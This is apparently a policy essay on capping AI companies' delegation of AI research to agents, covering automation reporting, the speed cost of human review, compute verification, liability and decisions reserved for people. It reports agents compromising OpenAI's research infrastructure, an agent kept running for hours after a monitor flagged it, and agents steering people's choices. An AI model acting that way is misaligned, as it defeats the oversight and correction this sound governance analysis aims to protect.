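Suppose a company has ten research projects with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. It might lead two or three tasks in every project, or all ten tasks in two projects and six in a third. The company would report 26% in both cases, but in the second, two projects would have no tasks led by a person.

If one of those projects develops safety tests for the next model, an AI could choose the wrong cases, run the tests and miss the gap when analysing the results. People would still approve the final report, but none of them would have worked through any step closely enough to notice what was missing.

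Agents are better at some tasks than others, which makes this kind of concentration likely. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own. They succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. A project made up mostly of such checks could be fully AI-led while the company's average level of delegation was still much lower.

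Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report automation levels for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. A cap would have to work the same way, because a company-wide ceiling of 30% would permit both of the cases above.

### Which proposals are caps

They also want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US standards body, to develop a common reporting standard quickly.

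| Subject | What a company would report | What would turn it into a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Review | The share of planted flaws that both AI monitors and people miss, and the time from an agent's action to a fix | A maximum miss rate or delay |
| Research direction | Automation levels, and the computing power agents can use without approval | A maximum for either |
| Reserved decisions | Which decisions only people may authorise | A ban on delegating anything on the list |
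| Independent judgment | The share of planted bad proposals that people reject | A pass mark |
| Breaches | Any reserved decision that an AI made anyway | A penalty |

As proposed, these measures only involve disclosure, so a company could report that AI led 26% of its work this year and 100% next year without breaking any rule. The list of reserved decisions comes closest to a cap, because a binding list would ban delegating those decisions to AI.

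Disclosure can still reveal problems that don't show up in the companies' own figures. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after that. The time to first review would have looked excellent, even though the agent could have kept working until the run was stopped. A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and people still read 50 a week, they would need almost two years to read them all, though they would presumably work faster in an emergency.

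AI companies have committed to very little that would limit delegation to AI. Senior staff currently decide whether to release or halt a system, but Pistillo and colleagues found it unclear which decisions any company would reserve for people however capable AI became. In a November securities filing, Anthropic said it was considering human approval for "certain decisions" but did not name them. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, but that promise doesn't limit how much of a permitted project AI may run.

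Outsiders can't easily verify what companies report either. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, extensive access to its internal data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers, which is plausible, but confidential reporting to a government would largely avoid that problem. Apollo recommends both confidential reporting and independent assessors. It already tests monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI, so it would probably benefit if outside assessment were required, but the redactions are a good argument for requiring it.

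### What it costs to keep people in the process

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 20 on decisions and reviews. AI makes the other 80 days of work ten times faster, so the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, and the company works about 3.6 times as fast. If AI also took over the human steps and did them ten times faster, the project would take ten days.

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers. If human steps take a fraction *h* of the original time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

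1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

With *h* at 20%, the process can never become more than five times as fast, however good the AI is.

| Speed-up of the automated steps | Days with human steps | Days without them | Gain from removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 60 | 50 | 1.2 times as fast |
| 10 times | 28 | 10 | 2.8 times as fast |
| 100 times | 20.8 | 1 | 21 times as fast |

The people take 20 days in every row, but their share of the project's time rises from a third in the first row to 96% in the last, so the pressure to remove them grows as automation improves. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has found Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This figure overstates the delay to the company because one person can run several sessions at once.

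A company can shorten the human steps without removing them. If a larger team cut them from 20 days to ten, the project in the middle row would take 18 days. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In August, one in ten people in OpenAI's research organisation used more than $7,000 of AI output a day at customer prices, far more than a reviewer's daily wage. Finding reviewers who understand the work may be harder.

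The table also exaggerates the gain from removing people, because it leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for computers to run their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough guess that research labour would have to become about five times as fast to double the overall pace of progress, and cites another model that implies eight times. Both figures are consistent with about 40% of the process not speeding up. If 40 of the 100 days are waiting time, making the automated steps ten times as fast shortens the project to 64 days if people keep their steps and 46 if those steps are automated too, so removing people makes the company only 1.4 times as fast.

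### Why a company loses ground by limiting itself

Suppose a company leads a rival by one year of research at the old pace, and keeps its human steps while the rival drops them. If automated steps run ten times as fast and nobody has to wait for computers, the rival catches up in about eight weeks. If waiting for computers took up 40 of every 100 days at the old pace, catching up takes about 20 months. The company might be able to keep a limit on delegation for a while in the second case, but hardly in the first.

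Measured progress is still much closer to the second case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's help with research probably explains most of that acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

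In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Anthropic argues that if one company paused alone, another would take the lead and little else would change.

Competition doesn't rule out every unilateral limit. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The danger was obvious and the pause was short, so this is weak evidence that a company would accept a permanent limit.

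OpenAI's next restriction shows how work can move around a narrow limit. In August it required its Astra models to run in more secure environments. The following week, the computing power going to Astra in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction probably served its purpose, because Astra was the model that worried the company, but it would have done little to slow research overall. Similarly, a company that capped delegation in one line of research might move its agents to another.

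### Common rules and verified limits

If a rule requires every company to keep the same human steps, each company takes 28 days and none falls behind the others. That is the main reason to legislate even if some companies would limit themselves voluntarily. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for both mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. In November, a California state agency recommended requiring companies to report their automation levels. But a national rule doesn't bind laboratories abroad, and slowing the research still delays whatever benefits it would bring the public.

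An international agreement would address competition from foreign rivals if each side could verify that the others were complying. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It would want several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreement on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. It also warns that companies can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos, and that whoever cheats could take the lead.

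Computing power is probably the easiest thing to check. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic describing it as "among the most verifiable inputs". Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log what every chip is doing, classify the work, and publish audited totals. In their example, research to improve AI capabilities falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%. They argue that basic logging would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. If that meant 6% of all computing power, a company allowed to use 20% for this research could secretly use 26%. That would be a substantial advantage, but far less than it could gain without a limit.

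A limit on computing power would make a delegation cap easier to keep, because companies would have less to gain from dropping their reviewers. Suppose an agreement halved the computing power available to the project above, so that 40 days of waiting became 80. The project would take 104 days with people and 86 without, so removing them would make it only 21% faster, compared with 39% before. The limit would not itself cap delegation, because a company could still let AI run all the research it was permitted to do.

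### Making companies pay for harm

Liability requires no agreement between rivals. If a company had to pay for all the damage its AI caused, it would keep people in the process wherever the damage they prevented would cost more than the delay. It could also choose the cheapest precautions without a regulator specifying them.

Liability works badly for the worst accidents. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so its owners would ignore most of the possible loss. It may also be impossible to trace harm to an AI's decision about training data two years earlier. American nuclear law partly addresses the first problem by making reactor operators carry insurance and share the cost when an accident exceeds one operator's cover. A similar pool for AI companies would give each one a financial reason to care whether its rivals delegate recklessly.

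Liability could also support a list of decisions reserved for humans. If an AI made a decision on the list, a court could presume the company was at fault unless the company proved otherwise. Companies would then want good records of who decided what.

### Letting AI help with the checking

A delegation cap could do harm if it treated every use of AI in review as a loss of oversight. Claude now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before engineers can merge it. Anthropic looked back at bugs that human engineers had missed and that had caused incidents on its public website. It found that this review would have caught about a third of them before they reached users.

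That does increase what people can oversee, although two thirds of the bugs would still have got through. A full assessment would also count false alarms. An AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code. The greater danger to oversight capacity is that people stop practising review because the AI reviewer is so good. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the strongest automated checker coped worst when the checker failed.

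A regulator could allow unlimited AI review but require two tests with planted flaws, one of the whole system and one of people working without the AI's flags. If the whole system caught 99% of the flaws and the people alone caught 20%, the company would be relying almost entirely on its AI monitors. Apollo has already tested AI monitors this way at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers behind them.

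### Reserving the decisions that are hard to reverse

A company can keep most of the speed it gains from automation if it reserves only a few decisions for people. If a project took 100 days and automation made the work ten times faster, full delegation would cut it to 10 days. Reserving decisions that took two of the original days would make it 11.8. If 40 of the original days were spent waiting for computers, which automation didn't shorten, the project would take 47.8 days with the reserved decisions and 46 without them. That is a difference of about 4%, so a rival would gain much less by refusing to follow such a rule when projects involve long waits for computers.

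Pistillo and colleagues list decisions that a standard might cover. The recommendations below rest on judgments about how much harm a mistake could do before people reversed it.

| Decision | Can people reverse it? | Reserve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening the monitoring of AI agents | Yes, but they may never learn what happened in the meantime | Yes |
| Using a new model inside the company | Partly, since it may already have altered code or training data | Yes |
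| Releasing a model to the public | They can withdraw an online service, but not a model that users have downloaded | Yes |
| Starting a very expensive training run | They can stop it, but the money is gone | Yes, above a set cost |
| Choosing the next small experiment | Easily | No |

There is some evidence for delegating the choice of the next research step. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and its best model in April 2026 suggested a better next step 64% of the time, up from 51% for its best model in November 2025. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Another copy of Claude judged the answers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But a poor choice of next step usually wastes only a little time.

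Reserving a decision for people achieves nothing if they approve whatever the AI proposes. In an experiment that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers secretly assigned people's AI agents an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than that figure suggests. Still, executives deciding whether to release a model should get part of their evidence from people or systems that had no role in writing the proposal.

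Those executives are hard to test because they make so few reserved decisions. Testing one reviewer at the benefits office takes 29 false cases, too many to hide among the ten reserved decisions a company might make in a year. The company could instead have an outside assessor write practice cases based on past releases and near misses, some sound and some flawed, and publish how many of each the executives got right.
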